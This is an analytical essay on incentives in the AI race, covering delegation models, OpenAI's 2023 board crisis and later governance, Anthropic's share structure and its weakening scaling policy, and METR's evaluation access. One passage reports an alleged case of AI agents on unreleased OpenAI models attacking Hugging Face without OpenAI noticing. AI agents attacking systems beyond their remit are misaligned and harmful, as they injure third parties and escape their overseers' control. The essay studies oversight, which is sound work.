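Luck matters more in *Delegation and Strategic Compensation in Tournaments* (Kräkel, 2000). Two firms spend money to improve their performance, and the one with the higher total of spending and luck wins. If they are evenly matched, a small change by one manager again leaves the other's best choice unchanged, so both owners ask their managers to maximize profit. There may also be unequal equilibria, in which one owner appoints an aggressive manager and the other a defensive one. The aggressive manager's spending discourages the defensive manager from spending, whereas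 a bolder manager at the second firm would only provoke the first firm to spend more. In a special case of the model, both owners can prefer this to an even race if the prize is large enough, because the even race becomes so expensive.

Englmaier (2010), in *Commitment in R&D Tournaments via Strategic Delegation to Overoptimistic Managers*, studies managers' beliefs instead of their pay. Two firms invest in research to cut their costs, and the one with the lower costs wins the whole market. Each manager gets a private benefit from winning, such as a promotion. An over-optimistic manager believes that the firm already has an advantage and that the rival's manager knows it. The manager therefore expects both sides to treat the race as uneven, thinks extra effort is less likely to decide it, and invests less. Both owners hire over-optimistic managers and save money on research.

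For example, suppose winning is worth 2 to a manager, luck can raise or lower each firm's costs by up to 1, and an investment of θ costs θ²/2. A realistic manager invests 1, at a cost of 0.5. A manager who imagines an advantage of 1 invests 0.5, at a cost of 0.125. If both firms have such managers, their investments are still equal, so their chances of winning stay the same and each owner saves 0.375. The most useful amount of over-optimism is largest when luck matters moderately. In this example, it falls from 1 to 0.75 if the effect of luck on costs is halved or increased by half.

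Englmaier describes this as a way for firms to escape a rat race, but the rat race comes largely from the managers' private desire to win. If the owners ran the research themselves, they would also invest 0.5. In the model, a manager's investment doesn't depend on how optimistic the rival's manager is, so each owner corrects their own manager's excess effort without influencing the rival. The result would be quite different for an executive who was over-optimistic about safety, because underestimating the danger of a disaster would give them less reason to slow down.

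### A cautious appointment in an AI race

The following example extends Roussel and colleagues' model to delegation, which they do not discuss. Suppose two equally capable players each have an owner, perhaps a board or an electorate, who appoints a manager to decide whether to race or pause. The winner takes everything (W = 1), and racing again gives a safety level s of 0.85. The uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, σ, is 0.1, so a player who races against a pausing rival wins about 82 per cent of the time.

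The manager's choice depends on the manager's own estimate of C, the cost of uncontrolled AI. In the model, the strength of the boost from racing is B = (1 − s)/σ = 1.5. If the rival pauses, a manager pauses too when

C ≥ W(1 − e⁻ᴮ)/[2(1 − s)] − 1 = 1.59.

If the rival races, a manager pauses anyway when

C ≥ sW(eᴮ − 1)/[2(1 − s)] − 1 = 8.86.

A manager whose C is between these figures copies the rival, so racing is a strategic complement, like a high price in the two-seller example. The payoffs to an owner whose own C is 4 or 1 are as follows.

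| | Owner with C = 4 | Owner with C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Own side races, rival pauses | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Own side pauses, rival races | −0.31 | 0.06 |
| Both race | −0.175 | 0.275 |

Suppose both owners have C = 4. If they decide for themselves, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and fear of the other side could leave them racing, with a payoff of −0.175 each. One owner can prevent this by appointing a manager with C = 10, who will pause whatever the rival does. The rival then does best by pausing too, and both owners get 0.5. A modeller who used the owner's C of 4 for that side, instead of the manager's 10, could not tell which outcome to expect.

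The appointment is risky if the owner has misjudged the rival. A rival with C = 1 would race against the cautious manager and leave the owner with −0.31. But when both sides would otherwise race, the appointment is worthwhile even if the chance that the rival pauses in response is only about 16 per cent.

If both owners have C = 1, the same appointment is a mistake. The rival races against the cautious manager and gets 0.57, while the owner gets about 0.06 instead of the 0.275 from a mutual race. This owner would do better with a manager with C = 4, who pauses if the rival pauses and races if the rival races. If both owners appoint such managers, a mutual pause worth 0.5 becomes stable, but a mutual race remains stable too. An owner who then replaced this manager with a more aggressive one would only bring about the mutual race. Anthropic's position may be similar to that of the manager with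 C = 4, since *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's stock-market filing to mean that it will pace only if the whole industry does.

An aggressive manager never helps in this version of the game, because no company that would otherwise race will pause when its rival races. The result depends on racing being a strategic complement, meaning that each company has more reason to race when its rival does, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. That seems plausible for AI but isn't certain. If a company could get so far ahead that its rivals gave up, as in Kräkel and Sliwka's extreme equilibria, its owners might want the most aggressive manager they could find.

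### Appointments that rivals can see and trust

Delegation can change a rival's behaviour only if the rival knows about it and expects it to last. In the quantity game, firm 2 cuts its output to 3 because it expects firm 1's manager to produce 6. Once firm 2 has made that cut, firm 1's owner would rather produce 4.5, which would raise firm 1's profit from 18 to 20.25. The owner therefore has a reason to renegotiate the manager's contract in secret. If firm 2 suspects this, it has no reason to cut its output to 3, and the advantage of delegating disappears.

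Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts and that owners rarely change those contracts. They argue that managers would eventually learn each other's incentives by competing repeatedly. The economist Michael Katz objected in 1991 that delegation can't work as a commitment if rivals can't observe the contracts. The objection is serious because companies have many ways to reward or instruct an executive in private.

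A test of the theory came in 2006, when new American rules required listed companies to publish more detail about executives' pay. Bloomfield (2021), in *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment*, found that firms with large market shares in industries where firms compete on quantity then added revenue-based pay for their chief executives. These industries also became more competitive, with higher spending on production and lower margins. In an earlier dissertation, Bloomfield reported that smaller firms and firms that compete on price did not respond in this way. This is fairly good evidence for the theory, since the firms that changed their pay were the ones with most to gain from visible aggression. The evidence comes from ordinary product markets, though, where rivals can read a pay formula in a public document.

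A manager's estimate of C is much harder to see. Public warnings about AI are weak evidence of it, since firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors can have reason both to warn and to race. A rival could learn more from a manager's past conduct, especially if the manager had given up money or a lead for safety.

A cautious appointment is most credible when the owner is already fairly worried about AI, because such an owner has less to gain from secretly renegotiating with the manager. In the AI example, an owner with C = 4 who has secured a mutual pause would not want to undo it, since racing would reduce the owner's payoff from 0.5 to 0.20. An owner with C = 1 could raise the payoff to 0.57 by secretly ordering the manager to race.

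Even the worried owner might want to replace the manager with someone less cautious if the rival races after all, because an owner with C = 4 then gets −0.31 by pausing and −0.175 by racing. Chief executives are also easier to replace than factories, and boards can change their minds quickly, as OpenAI's did when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and reinstated him within days. A rival that expects the manager to be replaced soon may ignore the appointment.

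### What AI executives are paid for

If owners were using pay to make AI executives more aggressive or cautious, they might reward market share, speed of development or safety. The published details of pay at Anthropic and SpaceX, which also has an AI business, are mostly about other things.

*Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year* (2026), a Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that new stock awards for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, depend partly on their staying at the company and partly on its going public. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the stock pays out in quarterly instalments over several years after the company goes public, and that all seven founders have nearly identical stakes. These terms give the founders a reason to stay and to care about the share price.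 In Fershtman and Judd's framework, such terms are closer to rewarding profit than to rewarding sales.

SpaceX has gone further in tying pay to particular goals. Gerut reports that it gave Elon Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards before it went public in June 2026. Both awards depend on the company's market value. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other also requires data centres in space. The data centre condition comes closest to rewarding him for building AI capacity. An award that pays nothing below a very high target may also encourage gambles, because the executive gains a lot from success and loses little more from a disaster than from an ordinary disappointment. Neither report mentions a safety target at either company.

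Pay may not be a good guide to the motives of people this rich. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stock, although the pledges are not legally binding. Fershtman and Judd point out that owners can also influence rivals without a special contract, by hiring a manager with a known inclination. They add that their model works the same way if managers propose the terms and investors choose among them. Investors make this kind of choice when they back a founder known for caution or haste.

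But they may just expect that founder to make them more money, and neither pay report contains evidence that anyone chose an AI company's chief executive to change a rival's speed. The choice could still have that effect. If a company's founders have C = 10 and its investors have C = 1, a rival that knows the founders are in control will respond to the founders' value. A modeller who used the investors' value would predict that both sides would race, even if the rival was worried enough to pause alongside the founders.

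## OpenAI's board, staff and investors since 2023

Even a company's directors can misjudge who controls it. On a Friday in November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and most of those who had removed him were giving up their seats.

### The nonprofit's legal power

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and the nonprofit's board kept control of both. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to trial testimony reported by Quartz (2026), but it had no board seat. The directors owed their duty to the mission, even when that meant losses for investors.

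OpenAI's board presents an unusual principal-agent problem because its principal was humanity, which has no access to board papers and cannot replace a director. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries under state law but does not supervise the nonprofit from day to day.

The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner came from outside. Once Sutskever sided with the three outsiders, they had four of the six votes.

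### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November the board announced Altman's departure, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his seat on the board and resigned from the company. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reports three more departures that day, including that of the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

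Murati spent the weekend trying to bring Altman and Brockman back, according to a newsletter account, *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. On Monday *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023) described them as already working there, but neither ever took the job.

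Also on Monday, OpenAI's employees began signing a letter to the board. By press counts, more than 700 of about 770 eventually signed. They threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him, and said Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Sutskever signed too, three days after helping to remove Altman. Meanwhile, Nadella called for changes in how OpenAI was run (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*).

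The employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and according to press reports, the dismissal put this sale in doubt.

Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to the same newsletter. Late on Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman. D'Angelo joined a new board with Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, and the other three directors who had voted for the dismissal left.

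### What participants later said under oath

The directors' preparations became public mostly through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that the outside directors had asked him for evidence against Altman. He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of habitual lying and of setting executives against one another. He didn't send it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. He had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

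Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever believed her accounts and did not check them with several of the other people involved. He said the board's process was rushed because of inexperience, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal.

Altman disputes the accusations. At the trial in 2026, Musk's lawyer told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that Altman had lied to or misled them. Altman answered that he did not know what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reported. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons and that he feared staff would leave en masse, according to Courthouse News.

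Sutskever also described a meeting at which executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. He recalled Toner replying that this would be consistent with the mission. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which the leaders of Anthropic, a rival, would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea and the other directors were more open to it, but the talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

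None of this shows that the directors were trying to slow AI development. An independent review completed in March 2024 found that they acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The review accepted that the directors had the discretion to dismiss Altman, but found that they had hurried, had not warned important stakeholders, and had not given him a chance to respond.

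### Formal and real authority

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal with formal authority has probability E of learning which project is best, and her agent has probability e. The principal chooses for herself if she is informed, but if only the agent is informed she accepts his proposal, because choosing blindly could be disastrous. The agent therefore effectively decides with probability (1 − E)e. If a board understands one decision in five and its chief executive understands nine in ten, the chief executive decides 72 per cent of the time, although the board could overrule him every time.

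This fits OpenAI before the dismissal fairly well. The outside directors depended on executives for information, so the chief executive's candour mattered a great deal to them and they needed Sutskever's memo. But after reading it they decided for themselves, so lack of information can't fully explain why their decision failed.

The board's attempt to remove Altman failed because he had several principals in practice, though not in law. The board could take away his job, Microsoft could take away money and computing power, and the employees could refuse to work for anyone else. The employees were formally Altman's agents, but they could make the board's authority worthless by leaving, since a company like OpenAI has little value without its researchers.

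### Which payoffs made the threats credible

Employees who sign a threat to resign lose little unless they carry it out. An invented example shows why the board still had reason to believe this one. Suppose an employee's shares are worth 1 if nobody leaves, and their value falls in proportion to the fraction of staff who leave, reaching 0 if everyone does. A job at Microsoft is worth 0.7. The employee then does better by leaving if more than 30 per cent of colleagues leave. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are therefore both stable outcomes.

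Now suppose losing Altman and perhaps the share sale cuts the value of the shares to 0.8, even if nobody else leaves. Employees then do better by leaving if they expect more than 12.5 per cent of their colleagues to leave. Anyone who had seen the letter had reason to expect far more. Even an employee who thought only two in five signatories would follow through would have expected about 36 per cent of the staff to leave.

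Microsoft's offer also had to be credible. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had completed the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman and his colleagues, and it estimated the cost of bringing them over at nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar's report of Nadella's testimony. That was almost twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, but it might well have been worthwhile, because Nadella said Microsoft had taken on a "massive dependency" on OpenAI for its core technology, GeekWire reported. Nadella also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. Still, Altman's return to OpenAI would save Microsoft the $25 billion, so the offer served Microsoft best if the board reinstated him before anyone moved.

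The directors' decision to dismiss Altman may have been rational. Suppose they valued keeping him at 0, replacing him without losing the staff at 1, and trying to replace him and failing at −1. Dismissing him was then worthwhile if they thought the staff were more likely than not to stay. Sutskever has said that he expected no strong reaction. A single director with full control and the same belief would have made the same mistake, so the failure does not show that the board was divided.

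A board willing to let its company collapse, as Toner's reported remark suggested OpenAI's was, has a strong bargaining position if the collapse would achieve something the board wants. But OpenAI's collapse would have sent most of its researchers to Microsoft, whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission. The research would probably have resumed there after an interruption, under managers OpenAI's board could not dismiss.

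### Would any cautious board have lost?

Altman later said on a podcast that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure. California Insider reported that when the remark came up at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Altman clarified that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors.

On a pessimistic reading, his remark implies that investors and staff will defeat any cautious board once a company is valuable enough. In the invented example, this is true if the shares are worth less than 0.7 without Altman, because each employee then prefers Microsoft whatever the others do. An explanation from the board then helps only if it persuades employees to give up money.

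The more hopeful reading is that this board failed because it prepared badly and explained almost nothing. If the shares are still worth 0.8 without Altman, the staff can all stay, and whether they do depends on what they expect of one another. The directors gave them little reason to expect their colleagues to stay. They didn't satisfy Nadella or even Shear, whom they had just appointed, and they lost the support of Murati, who had supplied most of the screenshots.

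The evidence of poor preparation is good, because both the review and Sutskever, one of the directors responsible, describe it. Sutskever had changed sides by then, however, and may have wanted to distance himself from the decision. Poor preparation explains why the board gave in so quickly, but it doesn't show that a better-prepared board would have won, because that board would have faced the same share sale and the same offer from Microsoft. The case is also weak evidence about a board that orders a slowdown, because employees who would not accept the unexplained dismissal of a popular chief executive might accept a two-month delay over a documented danger.

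The quarrel had no clear effect on the speed of the race. A model of OpenAI as a profit-maximising owner would not have predicted the dismissal, but it would have predicted who was in charge a week later. A model based on the directors' preferences would have predicted the dismissal, but it would have needed to include the staff's option of leaving to predict the reversal. The lasting effect may have been to give rivals less reason to expect a cautious decision by OpenAI's board to stand.

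### The 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and on 28 October 2025 OpenAI announced a different structure. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that also has a legal duty to pursue a stated mission.

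According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26 per cent of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. Investors previously had to give the nonprofit any profit above 100 times the value of their original holding, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The new shares have no such cap.

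These stakes imply that OpenAI is worth about $500 billion. If a more cautious pace cut that value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose $13 billion, Microsoft about $13.5 billion, and employees and other investors $23.5 billion. The Foundation can spend its share of any gains on charitable work, so even this cautious principal has a reason to want growth.

The attorneys general tried to keep shareholders' financial interests out of safety decisions. Under the conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board.

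The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains similar terms. As long as the Foundation holds a special class of shares, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Its board may decide to give up those shares. The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a change to the company's mission. The memorandum does not explicitly allow the attorney general to veto either change, but the notice would leave time to go to court.

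Critics doubt that the Foundation will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The dismissal of Altman was arguably an attempt to do so, but it lasted only four days. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Those nine would have to overrule decisions they had helped to make. One advantage of the overlap is that the Foundation's directors probably know much more about the business than the board of 2023 did.

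### Musk's lawsuit and the plans to list shares

Musk's lawsuit could have disrupted this structure, but it ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found after two hours that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that his lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult.

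Three weeks later OpenAI announced that it had filed confidential papers for a stock-market listing. It had not decided on the timing, and said that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing the work that safety and alignment would require (Ma 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Postponing a listing delays the quarterly scrutiny that might make it harder to slow research, though it does not slow research itself.

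By December OpenAI was planning to list in the first half of 2027. It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion in September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) attributes the lower targets to disappointing interest from investors. Investors can limit OpenAI's budget without a vote on its board. Buying listed shares would not let them appoint directors unless the Foundation agreed to share that right.

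### Who can order a slowdown now

An internal advisory group assesses a model's risks, and then Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether it is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee can overrule a decision to release. If Altman resisted the committee, the Foundation could replace the company's directors with people willing to dismiss him. That would repeat the conflict of 2023, but the board would have more explicit legal powers and its opponents would have much more money at stake.

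It is less clear who, besides Altman and the company's board, could order a pause in training. California's memorandum gives the committee oversight of safety in both development and deployment, but the strongest measure it names is halting a release. Unreleased models can also do harm. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and that OpenAI learned of this only when Hugging Face told it days later. If so, the committee could not have stopped the attack by halting a release, because the models were unreleased and nobody at OpenAI had noticed the attack.

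Christiano, a member of the committee, wrote in September in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. In terms of Roussel and colleagues' model, his estimate of C is probably high. But the company's behaviour will reflect that estimate only if he persuades the rest of the committee and the staff then stay.

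Halting one release would probably provoke less resistance than dismissing a chief executive. In the earlier example, if a delay cuts the value of employees' shares from 1 to 0.9, employees do better by leaving only if they expect more than 22 per cent of their colleagues to leave, compared with 12.5 per cent after Altman's dismissal. The committee could improve its chances further by publishing its reasons before rumours spread. As the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, it is hard to know how well such a company is governed because it has to disclose so little.

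Governments can also slow OpenAI down. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customer-by-customer approval, because of security concerns. California's lawsuit seeks a court order against both the Foundation and the company. Employees reversed the board's decision in 2023 by threatening to resign, but they could not reverse a court order that way. They could still leave for a rival, and the lawsuit names only OpenAI.

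## Anthropic's trust, founders and promises to slow down

Anthropic's founders have much stronger legal control than OpenAI's directors had in practice in 2023. Seven former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021, and all seven still ran it together when it filed to go public in October 2026. The share sale raised a record $81.3 billion the following month, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but it gave the buyers almost no say.

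Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for that sale, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Unlike OpenAI's directors, who may consider only the mission on questions of safety, Anthropic's must also consider what a pause would cost investors, though they have a lot of freedom in how they weigh it.

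### The founders' share

A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters that stockholders decide. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the share pays nothing and that Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. Holders of the ordinary Class A shares divide the other 49.9 per cent.

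The founders control far more of the company than they own. Each has about 240 million ordinary shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The seven founders therefore own about 10 per cent between them, and would own about 2 per cent after giving away the 80 per cent they have pledged. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out that without the special share, they would have had only limited influence after the listing.

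A majority of the remaining founders decides how to vote the share. If they disagree along a single scale from caution to speed, the seven should vote as their median member, the fourth most cautious, would. If one founder leaves, the other six could split three against three. In a tie, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders, which leaves the decision to the public.

The founders lose control after 90 days with fewer than three of them at the company. Until then, two out of three founders could cast a majority of the votes.

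### The trust's majority

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. It has no financial stake in the company, and its power does not expire. In October 2026 it had one vacant seat and four trustees: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

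Shortly before the filing, a vacancy left the trust without a majority of the sitting directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of its directors had resigned in May and it had not replaced him. The board then had three directors chosen by the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. As chief executive, Dario Amodei breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so he could have won any vote that set the trust's three directors against the other three, except perhaps one on his own dismissal. The trustees could have changed this at any time by filling the seat.

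The trust's powers can also change. Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected most changes to come from the trustees with the board's agreement, but that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. loops found no such override in the company's charter, which requires the trust's consent to turn its special share into ordinary stock. loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

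The listing also gave Anthropic's employees a formal role, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to get a comparable say. Employees who aren't founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. Before the listing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On that reading, the employees are a veto player, a body whose agreement is needed to change policy, because the founders cannot overrule the trust without them.

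### Who would have to agree to a costly pause

Pausing a training run is a management decision, so Amodei could order a pause without asking stockholders. The directors supervise him and could object. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They would influence the decision mainly through the directors they choose. Investors who disliked the pause could sell their shares but could not outvote the founders.

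Anthropic's structure makes it fairly easy for the founders to hold the company back, but much harder for anyone else to impose a pause that Amodei opposed. The trust's directors would have to order the pause and be willing to dismiss him if he refused. If they hesitated, the trustees could replace them. The founders might then ask employees to help them overrule the trust, and even if that failed, researchers could leave for a rival.

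Money also limits the founders. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing and about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and it could keep selling its existing models during a pause, so a pause of a few months looks affordable. A long pause would be riskier because rivals might take the customers whose payments Anthropic needs to meet its commitments.

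A pause would also cost the founders money. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share, and at the midpoint each founder's holding was worth about $18 billion. If a pause cut the share price by a tenth, each would lose about $1.8 billion, but $1.4 billion of that would come out of money they had already pledged to give away. A founder who cares mostly about personal wealth would hardly notice the loss, while one who wants to fund good causes has the same reason as OpenAI's Foundation to want growth.

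### From a promise to pause to a call for everyone to pace

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion. The policy sorted AI systems into safety levels and listed the safeguards that each level required. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the company's scaling got ahead of its safeguards.

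*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* compares the policy to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. One longtime critic says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". Unlike Ulysses, who could not untie himself, Anthropic's board only had to consult the trust before amending the policy. The first version also allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe.

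Anthropic changed the policy considerably in October 2024, saying it had learned from a year's experience to be more flexible. The new version still required a pause in training if a model was about to become too capable for the company's security. However, Anthropic now reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, arguing that its own models would then add little to the total risk. Unlike the earlier emergency exception, which covered a rogue state, this one could apply to an ordinary competitor.

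In May 2025, just before it first applied its level 3 protections to a new model, Anthropic dropped the requirement that they stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticised the company for weakening the standard days before it had to meet it. Anthropic still promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, but the weaker standard made a pause less likely.

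Anthropic largely gave up the promise in February 2026. Earlier versions of its policy had committed it not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, apart from the exceptions for a rogue state and for a less careful rival. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would consider delaying development if it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told *Time* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping while competitors carried on. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm.

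Kaplan's reason is serious because, in Roussel and colleagues' model, a player that pauses while its rival races gives up much of its chance of winning and still faces the rival's risk of catastrophe. In the earlier example with two equal players, the 2023 promise would suit a player whose C (the cost of uncontrolled AI) is above 8.86, who pauses even if the rival races. The 2026 policy is closer to what suits a player with a C between 1.59 and 8.86, who wants to copy the rival.

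The founders' estimate of C need not have fallen between the two versions. They may have made the original promise hoping that other companies would copy it and governments would make it compulsory, then withdrawn it when that didn't happen. In September 2026 Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. That call and the company's apparent refusal to slow down alone both fit a C in the middle range. But they would also fit a company that wants its rivals to slow down and doesn't intend to go first, so a rival could learn little from them.

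### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's policy also sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, based roughly on a doubling of the pace of progress. In a public risk report in August 2026, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

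Brinsa adds that, by METR's calculation, one of the main measures in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe the speed-up as about two than as below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the company's early warning threshold.

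On the same day in November, METR published its own estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main benchmark index gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

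These figures don't prove that Anthropic crossed a threshold at exactly two. They are better evidence against the wording of the August report, because the public did not learn of the company's private doubts. A founder who owned the whole company would have had the same reason to prefer the milder wording, so the episode is weak evidence about internal division.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy covers both expected and observed acceleration, so the distinction did not change the result.

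Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training. Since February the policy had relied mainly on risk reports, in which the company assesses the danger from its models and explains its safeguards. If a required safeguard was not in place at this point, the company had to explain why, whereas the 2023 policy could have required a pause. Anthropic completed its record share sale within weeks.

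### What METR can publish

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company wants outsiders to see that information and share reasoned conclusions about it.

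Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can remove non-public information from METR's reports. METR may then disclose that Anthropic did so, and whether a finding depends significantly on what it removed.

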